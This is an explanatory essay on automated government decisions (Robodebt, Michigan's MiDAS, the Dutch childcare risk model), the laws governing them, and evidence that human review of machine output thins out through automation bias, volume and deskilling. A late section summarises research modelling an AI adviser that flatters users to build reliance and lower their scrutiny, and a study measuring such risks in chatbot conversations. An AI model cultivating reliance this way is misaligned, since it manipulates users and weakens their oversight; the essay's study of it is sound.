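Before Robodebt, a compliance officer who noticed a discrepancy examined the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, used legal powers to get information from the employer. Officers seldom averaged income, and when they did, the recipient had often agreed that the average was accurate. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes, described what changed, and Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the main passages.

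Under the new scheme, recipients had to go online and disprove the figure or accept the debt. Some of the periods went back five years, and nobody had warned people at the time that they would need proof. Murphy notes that many found it very hard to get old payslips and bank statements. A Centrelink whistleblower said in early 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that recipients or their employers had already supplied.

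Robodebt was at step 4 of the five steps of delegation, where the system decides unless a person objects. Recipients had to object themselves, rather than a caseworker with access to the file. They had fewer records than the department and often little money or time to fight the decision.

Comparing records was still useful. For about 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 people in the later class action, the department had worked out the debts largely from payslips, bank statements and similar evidence. Murphy thought these people's claims against the government were weak. If the software had only listed discrepancies for officers to investigate, they could have used it to find real overpayments without demanding money from people who owed none.

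### Five years of objections

The first objections came before the scheme started. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be lawful. In February 2015, officials told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. Beach (2026) quotes these findings from the Royal Commission in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment approving a second settlement. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

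The pilot's results implied that 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. Senior managers went ahead because they measured success by the number of reviews and the amount saved.

By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions on people's appeals. Each decision applied to one person's debt, and the software kept using the same rule on everyone else. The department did not appeal to a court, which could have decided the question for everyone. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-instance tribunal decisions that involve important points of benefits law, so that the next person with the same problem can find them.

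The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined Robodebt in early 2017. According to the Royal Commission, the Department of Social Services hid critical information from his office and told it that the scheme was lawful. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, quotes Holmes as dismayed that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other oversight bodies did not really hinder the scheme.

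Legal action ended the practice of raising debts on averages alone. In one early test case, the department dropped its claim against a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, before a judge could rule on averaging. In November 2019, the government announced that it would stop the practice, and on 27 November it conceded in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, that her debt was invalid. The law firm Gordon Legal had filed the class action eight days earlier. In *Accountability and justice* (2022), a Senate committee asked why the practice had ended only after the courts became involved. One answer is that each earlier objection threatened only a single debt, which the department could drop while keeping the scheme.

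### What a refund could not repair

Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them by methods including docking benefits, seizing tax refunds and using debt collectors. In 2020 it reduced the debts based on averaged income to zero and began refunding the money. The scheme was meant to save money, but by 2023 it had cost the government A$565 million overall, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

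The 2021 settlement added A$112 million. Murphy thought at the time that the evidence pointed to a massive blunder and did not show that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. Then the Royal Commission made thousands of internal documents public, and two victims applied to reopen the case. In June 2026 Beach set the old settlement aside and approved a new one worth up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million for compensation. Eligible people can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment.

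AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September 2026 that about 125,000 people would share the compensation before the end of the year. Under the slower timetable in Beach's judgment, the last fixed payments are due by February 2027 and the last individual ones by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

Some of the victims died by suicide. Where a Robodebt contributed to a death, the new settlement pays up to A$50,000 to people close to the person who died if they developed a psychiatric illness as a result. Beach said no amount of money could make up for the suffering.

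### A simple rule

Robodebt did not use machine learning. In *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures* (Bushell-Embling, 2023), Anton van den Hengel, the director of a research centre in Adelaide, says that the scheme applied an ordinary human decision at scale. He is right, since a spreadsheet could do the calculation above. In Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a Senate committee adds that automated decisions existed before AI and range from formulas written into law to systems that learn from data.

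The case is still relevant to delegation because the department delegated the finding that a particular person owed money. A language model could have made that finding with the same deadlines and letters, and the same lack of staff to check it. It might have made fewer mistakes, or accounted for variation in a casual worker's income, but the person receiving the letter would still have had to prove the finding wrong.

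Decisions made by a fixed rule are also easier to undo than those made by a learned model. Anyone who understood averaging could show Robodebt's error with a few payslips. Once the government admitted the error, it could identify the debts that relied on averages and cancel them together. If a learned model had weighed hundreds of features differently for each person, officials could not have used one error to work out which other decisions were wrong. They might have had to review every case again, so Robodebt was probably one of the easier systems of its size to reverse.

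### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) in October 2013. The system compared benefit claims with employers' records and put questionnaires about discrepancies in claimants' online accounts. Claimants had ten days to answer. Many had found work and no longer checked their accounts, but the system could treat a failure to answer as evidence of fraud. In the federal lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, former claimants alleged that it also spread quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt later did with annual earnings.

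A finding of fraud carried a penalty of four times the overpayment. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 therefore owed $5,000, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

The state later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Of the 40,195 that MiDAS had made without human involvement, 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings, or 70%, were wrong. Staff involvement may not explain the lower error rate, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

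Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015. The agency stopped making fraud findings automatically that August, after 22 months, and a settlement in 2017 committed it to reviewing past cases. It refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could also claim damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay another $20 million. By then some victims had gone through bankruptcy, and a refund could not restore their credit or the plans they had given up.

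### The Dutch risk model

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax office checks their entitlement afterwards. For years, officials and judges read the law as all or nothing. If a parent received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid the last €300 of her own share, she could have to repay the full €10,000. (These figures are invented, but many real demands were in the tens of thousands.)

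From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a risk model to help choose which applications to check. The model learned from past cases which features were associated with errors and gave each application a score between 0 and 1. Officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reports in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials were not told why an application had a high score. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's risk factors had included whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory.

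Summaries of the scandal often overstate the model's role. Many parents came under suspicion through investigations of childminding agencies, not because of a score. Officials decided to reclaim the money, and the all-or-nothing rule made those decisions ruinous. For about seven years, the model directed more scrutiny at some families than at others under that rule.

Parents and their lawyers had complained for years, and the Dutch ombudsman criticised the tax office in 2017. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, and the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, then forced the disclosure of much of what had happened. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law in October 2019. The tax office stopped using the model in mid-2020 while the data protection authority was investigating. The government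 resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry.

The state has paid recognised victims at least €30,000 each, but it cannot undo the years their children spent in poverty. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 2,000 children of affected parents whom the authorities had placed in care. It found no sign that these children were placed in care more often than children in similar families, so the scandal may not have caused the placements. Parents probably can't learn from this comparison whether the scandal led to their own child's placement.

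| | Robodebt | MiDAS fraud findings | Dutch risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Fixed rule | Fixed rules | Model that learned from past cases |
| Launch to halt | July 2015 to November 2019 (4 years 4 months) | October 2013 to August 2015 (1 year 10 months) | 2013 to mid-2020 (about 7 years) |
| Share found wrong | All debts that relied on averages alone were invalid; how many people owed nothing is unknown | 85% of fully automatic findings | Unknown |
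| What forced the change | Cases in the Federal Court | A lawsuit in a US federal court | Press and parliament, then the data protection authority |
| Lasting harm | Deaths and psychiatric illness | Bankruptcies | Years of poverty and family breakdown |

The last row does not depend much on a system's accuracy. Even a system that wrongly accuses only one person in a hundred can ruin that person before an appeal succeeds. Pausing debt collection during the appeal would prevent some of this harm. The Royal Commission recommended such a pause for Australian benefits, except where the law explicitly allows collection to continue.

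### When does a score count as a decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a ban with three exceptions. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it and provides safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

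An organisation could try to avoid the ban by having an employee click "approve" on everything. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied a similar test to Uber's dismissal of drivers for alleged fraud. It found that human involvement in some of those decisions was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied.

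The SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21, December 2023) dealt with a decision that two organisations had split. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sells that score to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her only general information about its method. It called the details a trade secret and said that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

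The Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the woman could not have got an explanation from either company, since the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would say that it had decided nothing. The referring German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice did not say how far below "almost all" a lender's reliance can fall before Article 22 stops applying. A hiring score that employers follow nearly every time would probably count, but a score they weigh alongside other serious considerations might not.

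In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court added that people must get an understandable account of how an organisation actually used their data to reach such a result, not just a formula. If the agency says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to submit the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

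Of the three benefit scandals, Robodebt and Michigan's automatic fraud findings would have been clear cases for Article 22 had it applied there, though a government can pass a law to authorise such decisions. The Dutch model is harder to classify because its score selected people for a check and officials then made the decision. A court would have to ask whether the selection itself affected parents seriously enough for Article 22 to apply, or whether the officials drew strongly on the score.

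Article 22 could also help with the problem of the 29 tribunal decisions. European data protection authorities can order an organisation to stop processing data in a certain way for everyone, without waiting for each person to appeal. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use by specifying that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even when a person could have made it.

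### Oversight built into the system

While Article 22 gives rights to the person who faces the decision, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. However, the law cannot guarantee that these people will catch errors in practice.

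High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, and decisions on public benefits. The duties were due to apply to these uses from August 2026, but a law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. Companies had reasonably complained that the technical standards they needed for compliance were not ready, but the postponement gives organisations another 16 months to build their work around systems not designed to meet Article 14.

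Robodebt would probably fall outside the AI Act even after 2027, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. That exclusion makes sense for a law about AI, but the harm to a benefit recipient does not depend on how the software works. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers both fixed rules and learned models.

### Looser rules in Britain and a new one in California

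The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced most of it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now automate significant decisions on most of the legal grounds for processing personal data, including their own legitimate interests. The stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must still inform people about significant automated decisions, let them comment and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request.

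Under the old rules, an organisation needed one of three narrow justifications before it could make a decision without a person involved. Under the new law, it can usually go ahead, and the person affected has to ask for a human. Robodebt also shifted the burden of acting first onto the person affected, but the new law requires the organisation to tell people about their rights, and the decision itself must still be lawful. This may be a reasonable trade for a refused phone contract. It is riskier when the people affected are ill, busy or afraid of officials, since they are the least likely to object.

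The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful. Their regulations could close or widen the loophole of having an employee approve everything the system decides.

California has moved towards more protection. A law signed on 30 September 2026 bans employers from firing people based solely on an AI's decision. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on automated management in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements would cover even harmless tools. Under the new law, employers may still use AI to monitor workers, score them and recommend whom to dismiss, as long as a person makes the decision. The law's effect will depend heavily on what courts accept as a decision made by a person.

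Regulations under California's privacy law offer one possible standard. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people must notify them and, in many cases, let them opt out. These duties don't apply if a person involved in the decision knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who receives 200 recommended dismissals and signs them all in one afternoon would have trouble meeting the review requirement.

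### Systems that an agency cannot do without

Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands could stop these systems and still pay benefits. Robodebt was an extra effort to recover old money, so ending it cost the government some hoped-for savings but left no essential work undone. The government had planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies for each year. At that pace, the whole list would have taken them about 43 years (866,857 / 20,000). The department could accept that delay because it had no obligation to pursue every old discrepancy.

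An agency would be in a different position if it received 800,000 new claims a year, used software to decide all of them, and had only enough staff left to handle 20,000. A court would then have to choose between allowing unlawful decisions and leaving almost all claims undecided. It might let the system run while the agency hires and trains people. None of the three cases involved this, and they provide little evidence of how long such a transition would take or what would happen to claimants in the meantime.

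Michigan came closest. The agency had cut about a third of its staff around the time MiDAS started, according to press reports. In 2015 it switched off the automatic fraud findings but kept using MiDAS for years to handle ordinary claims and payments. The agency could separate the harmful part of the system from the part it needed. That may be much harder with a single model that reads a claim, judges it and writes the letter.

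Some failures are also more likely to become known than others. Robodebt's letters demanding money gave hundreds of thousands of people a reason to complain. Software that quietly underpaid every claimant by 5% would cause no such outcry, and might run for decades before anyone had grounds to sue. The reversals on record therefore probably come from more visible errors.

In Australia, the Integrated Assessment Tool determines how much support older people get for care at home. Assessors enter the information but cannot change the result, even if they consider it clinically wrong. In October 2026 the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, called the algorithm unfair and said it lacked proper human control, according to UA.News' *Омбудсман Австралії назвав алгоритм оцінки догляду за літніми несправедливим*, which relays a report in *The Guardian*. Since July, assessors have been able to refer mistakes to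 the health department. Anderson doubts this is enough and wants the law to let assessors correct the results themselves.

In 2023, the Royal Commission recommended that people have a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, that agencies open their rules and algorithms to independent experts, and that the government consider a body to audit such systems. More than three years later, Australia still had no general framework for automated decisions. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reported in November 2026 that the government had finished consulting the public in January 2025 but had given no date for a draft law. In September, Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced her own bill, which would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain them and offer a review.

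The government could still return care decisions to the assessors fairly easily, because they already visit applicants and fill in the forms. But Anderson also found that the department had not checked whether all the assessors had the clinical qualifications their work requires. If an assessor's job is only to enter answers, an agency has little reason to pay for clinical training, and after a few years it may have nobody who can tell when the tool is wrong.

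## Do the people who check the machine really check it?

Suppose software sends 10,000 cases a day to ten reviewers who each work seven hours. They have about 25 seconds per case. If a proper check takes five minutes, they can check 840 cases a day, about 8% of the total. Properly checking every case would take about 119 reviewers.

Twenty-five seconds can be enough for a person to check a machine's work. Radiologists in the German breast-screening study usually needed less than that for examinations that software had tagged as normal. Nobody can check five years of payslips that quickly, but an agency that gave its reviewers 25 seconds for each debt could still report that a person had looked at every one.

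### Twice as much code

Software companies keep unusually good records of who checked what. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague can comment on, send back for corrections or approve before the change goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 196,212 pull requests made at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

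The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI tools reviewed about 19% of pull requests at first and 84% by the end. Combining the shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to human review:

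| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but only because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, and approved twice as many without comment. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

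He and colleagues describe the merge rate (the share of pull requests accepted) and the revert rate (the share that undo earlier changes) as flat, although the merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. The flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Perhaps the code was good enough that lighter review did no harm. But people revert a change only after someone notices a fault, and the revert rate misses slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

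The reviewers don't seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments. Checking seems to have become thinner because there was more to review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a similar pattern in open-source projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier level for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% for the rest, while the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Reviewers were therefore probably writing about as many comments as before, but on nearly three times as much code. For the few dozen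 accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter, the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from about 50% to below 30%.

Other projects appear to check even less. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of accepted pull requests written by a person with AI got no review or comment from anyone else. Bodkin and colleagues found that people reviewed most AI-assisted pull requests, perhaps because their sample came from prominent AI developers and other large organisations, which are more likely to require review.

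### Following wrong advice

Giving reviewers more time would not solve the whole problem, because the machine's suggestion also affects how they look at a case. Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong suggestion, or to overlook something because the machine did not flag it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

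| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped them, so it probably overstates the harm done by the wrong ones. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that no patient's care depended on the answers and that real systems make far fewer errors. But frequent errors might have made the radiologists more suspicious, so automation bias could be stronger with a system that is nearly always right.

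Experience gave better protection in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI wrongly marked harmless features of blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

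Software can also mislead people by failing to mark something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. Of the cancers that the software missed, the readers found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it.

In a 2025 University of Washington study, *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates for 16 occupations, sometimes with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the advice strongly favoured one group, they followed it about 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters, and the candidates were equally qualified, so following the advice was a reasonable way to break a tie in any single case. But an employer that breaks thousands of ties the same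 way discriminates, even though no individual choice looks like a mistake.

Training may not prevent automation bias. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had no such errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. In another experiment, physicians did about as badly when they believed the wrong advice came from a human expert, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be the ordinary difficulty of judging advice.

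Several of these experiments used advice that the researchers had written or altered, so better models do not make them obsolete. A newer system would give wrong advice less often, but the experiments measure what people do when the advice is wrong.

### Ignoring good advice

People also reject advice they should have taken. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians with access may have asked poor questions or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not measure why they gained so little.

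GPT-4 is now an old model, and results with it depended on the task. In a 2025 trial by much the same team, 92 physicians made treatment decisions rather than diagnoses, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something looked more promising.

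The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most tested systems much weaker than today's. If the pattern still holds, human review will more often reduce accuracy as the machines improve. That would be a reason for less review, at least where accuracy is all that matters and someone has measured it.

An average can also hide reviewers who are worth keeping. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied US judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm would have, while the other 10% made more accurate ones.

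Reviewers can also catch real errors under ordinary working conditions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software helps child-welfare staff decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault gave some families the wrong risk score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The staff also had the caller's account and the family's records to work from, which put them in a stronger position than a radiologist who has only the image the software analysed.

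### Losing practice

A reviewer who leaves most of the work to a machine may become worse at doing it herself. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the procedure. In one randomised trial, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI, compared with 40.4% when they didn't.

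Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Because the study was not a randomised trial, the patients in the second period may have differed from those in the first, or something else at the centres may have changed. Sánchez, whose review describes the study, calls the result an early signal. The study covers a few months in one country and does not show whether the doctors would have recovered with practice. It also does not show whether they had lost skill or had only become less attentive without the software's help.

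A later prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, was designed to track whether doctors improve or get worse as they use the software. Its introduction notes that recent studies in everyday practice have cast doubt on how much the AI helps. If the gain with AI is small, even a modest loss of skill could cancel it out.

Programmers may face a similar problem. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding faults than those who didn't. Reviewers need these skills. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

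Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The colonoscopy case is more worrying because a doctor needs the same skill to notice what the software has missed.

### Better machines, fewer corrections

Outcomes can improve even as people contribute less to them. Suppose that a machine makes 10 errors in every 100 cases and reviewers catch 80% of them. A newer machine makes only 2, but the reviewers have come to trust it and catch only 20%. (These figures are invented to show how the two trends can go together.)

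| Per 100 cases | Older machine | Newer machine |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the machine | 10 | 2 |
| Errors that people correct | 8 | 0.4 |
| Errors that remain | 2 | 1.6 |

The final result is better, with 1.6 errors instead of 2, but people now make one twentieth as many corrections. With the older machine, they corrected one in every 12 or 13 cases they checked, and now they correct one in 250. The ten reviewers sharing 10,000 cases a day would make about 40 corrections a day, or four each.

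People may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, because rare things are hard to spot. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

Without reviewers, the newer machine would leave 2 errors per 100, the same as the old arrangement, so a manager looking at the table could reasonably ask whether the reviewers are worth their salaries. Much of their value is in catching errors if the machine gets worse, perhaps because the law changes or a different kind of applicant appears. If the newer machine went back to 10 errors per 100, reviewers who still caught only 20% would let 8 through, four times as many as under the old arrangement. They might become more alert, but only once they noticed the problem.

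### An adviser that gains from reliance

An AI adviser can also influence how closely its user checks it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a system that can only give advice. In each round, the user either acts on the advice or does what she would have done anyway. The chance that she acts on it is ε, which changes from round to round:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

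Here η is how much the latest message builds the user's reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. In Oberman's example, reliance does not fade and a reliance-building message has η = 0.01. If ε starts at 0, one such message raises it to 1% and a second raises it to 1.99%.

The adviser earns approval from the user and follows the policy that earns the most over time. It can give a plain, helpful answer or send a message that builds reliance, such as a flattering one. The reliance-building message is slightly less useful and lowers approval by 0.1 units now, but a user who relies on the adviser questions it less and rates it higher. Each increase of 0.01 in ε therefore adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round, and each round counts 5% less than the one before.

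In a 15-round session, an adviser that opens with a reliance-building message later gains 0.097 units from it, which is less than it loses by sending it. In a 16-round session, the later gain is 0.102 units, which is more than the loss. One extra round is therefore enough to change the same adviser's best policy.

If the relationship continues indefinitely, the adviser's best policy with these numbers is to build reliance for 64 rounds and then give plain answers. By then the user follows the advice 47% of the time. In the example, she would always do a difficult task she values if left alone, but the advice steers her towards an easier one. She then abandons the valued task in nearly half of the rounds. If each round counts only 1% less than the one before, the adviser keeps building reliance until ε reaches about 90%.

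At launch, the user does not yet rely on the adviser at all, so a safety test then would not show how reliant she might become. Oberman shows that clearing the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance, provided that this also resets the user's reliance. A fixed limit on ε would restrict how much control she can lose from then on. Neither measure undoes what she has already done on bad advice, and both make the adviser somewhat less helpful.

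The model contains no data about real users, and Oberman chose the numbers for illustration. It leaves out a user who learns something from the advice and then makes a different plan of her own, as a good reviewer does. It also leaves out loss of skill, which could make matters worse even if the adviser had no incentive to do so.

### Advice in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of harmful reliance in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. One AI model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of risk: that the AI would give the user a false picture of reality, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions and actions that depend on their values. The researchers read summaries of groups of conversations,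 not the private chats.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk that the user would form a false picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Risks rated moderate or severe appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

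These ratings measure the potential for harm. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message the AI had written. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted or otherwise misaligned actions in 0.018%. In conversations with moderate or severe risk, users typically asked for verdicts or scripts and accepted them, seldom objecting.

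Sharma and colleagues consider the rates of actual harm a lower bound, because many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but errors by the rating model could also inflate the figures. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on the four-level scale, so it could still confuse "moderate" with "severe". Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly flagged even one ordinary conversation in 1,000, the false cases would outnumber the severe ones reported. The study also covers only one company's service, and most of its evidence comes from single conversations, while reliance may build up over months.

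In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, they rated those with moderate or severe risk more positively than average. This fits Oberman's assumption that approval rises with reliance, but people may just like an AI that agrees with them. The share of conversations with moderate or severe risk also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

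### Ben Green's objection

Laws often respond to the risks of automation by requiring human oversight, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect of them. The requirement can then make things worse by letting an agency defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who checks it. That person may also be blamed when a system they neither chose nor understood goes wrong.

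Some flaws are invisible to anyone who reviews one case at a time. Sánchez describes software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals were using before anyone had tested it independently. In a check of 38,455 hospital stays, the software missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not calculate either figure.

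In another case, software chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software selected too few Black patients. A nurse could have confirmed that every cost prediction was reasonable without discovering that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

Before the agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives could then reject the proposal.

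### Designing a better review

Defenders of human review can reply that many of the failures above came from poor design. A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first, has 25 seconds and needs permission to disagree will probably agree with it. Changing those conditions should help, and some evidence suggests that it does.

Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before using AI advice, including one that asked for their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the advice did, but participants liked them less. If reviewers recorded their own judgement first in every case, an organisation that bought software to save reading time would lose much of the saving, but it could ask them to do this for a random sample.

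According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch has also suggested showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. A 1996 experiment cited by Bodkin and colleagues offers some support for accountability. Explanations are a weaker remedy. Sánchez warns that they can increase trust without helping doctors tell right answers from wrong ones.

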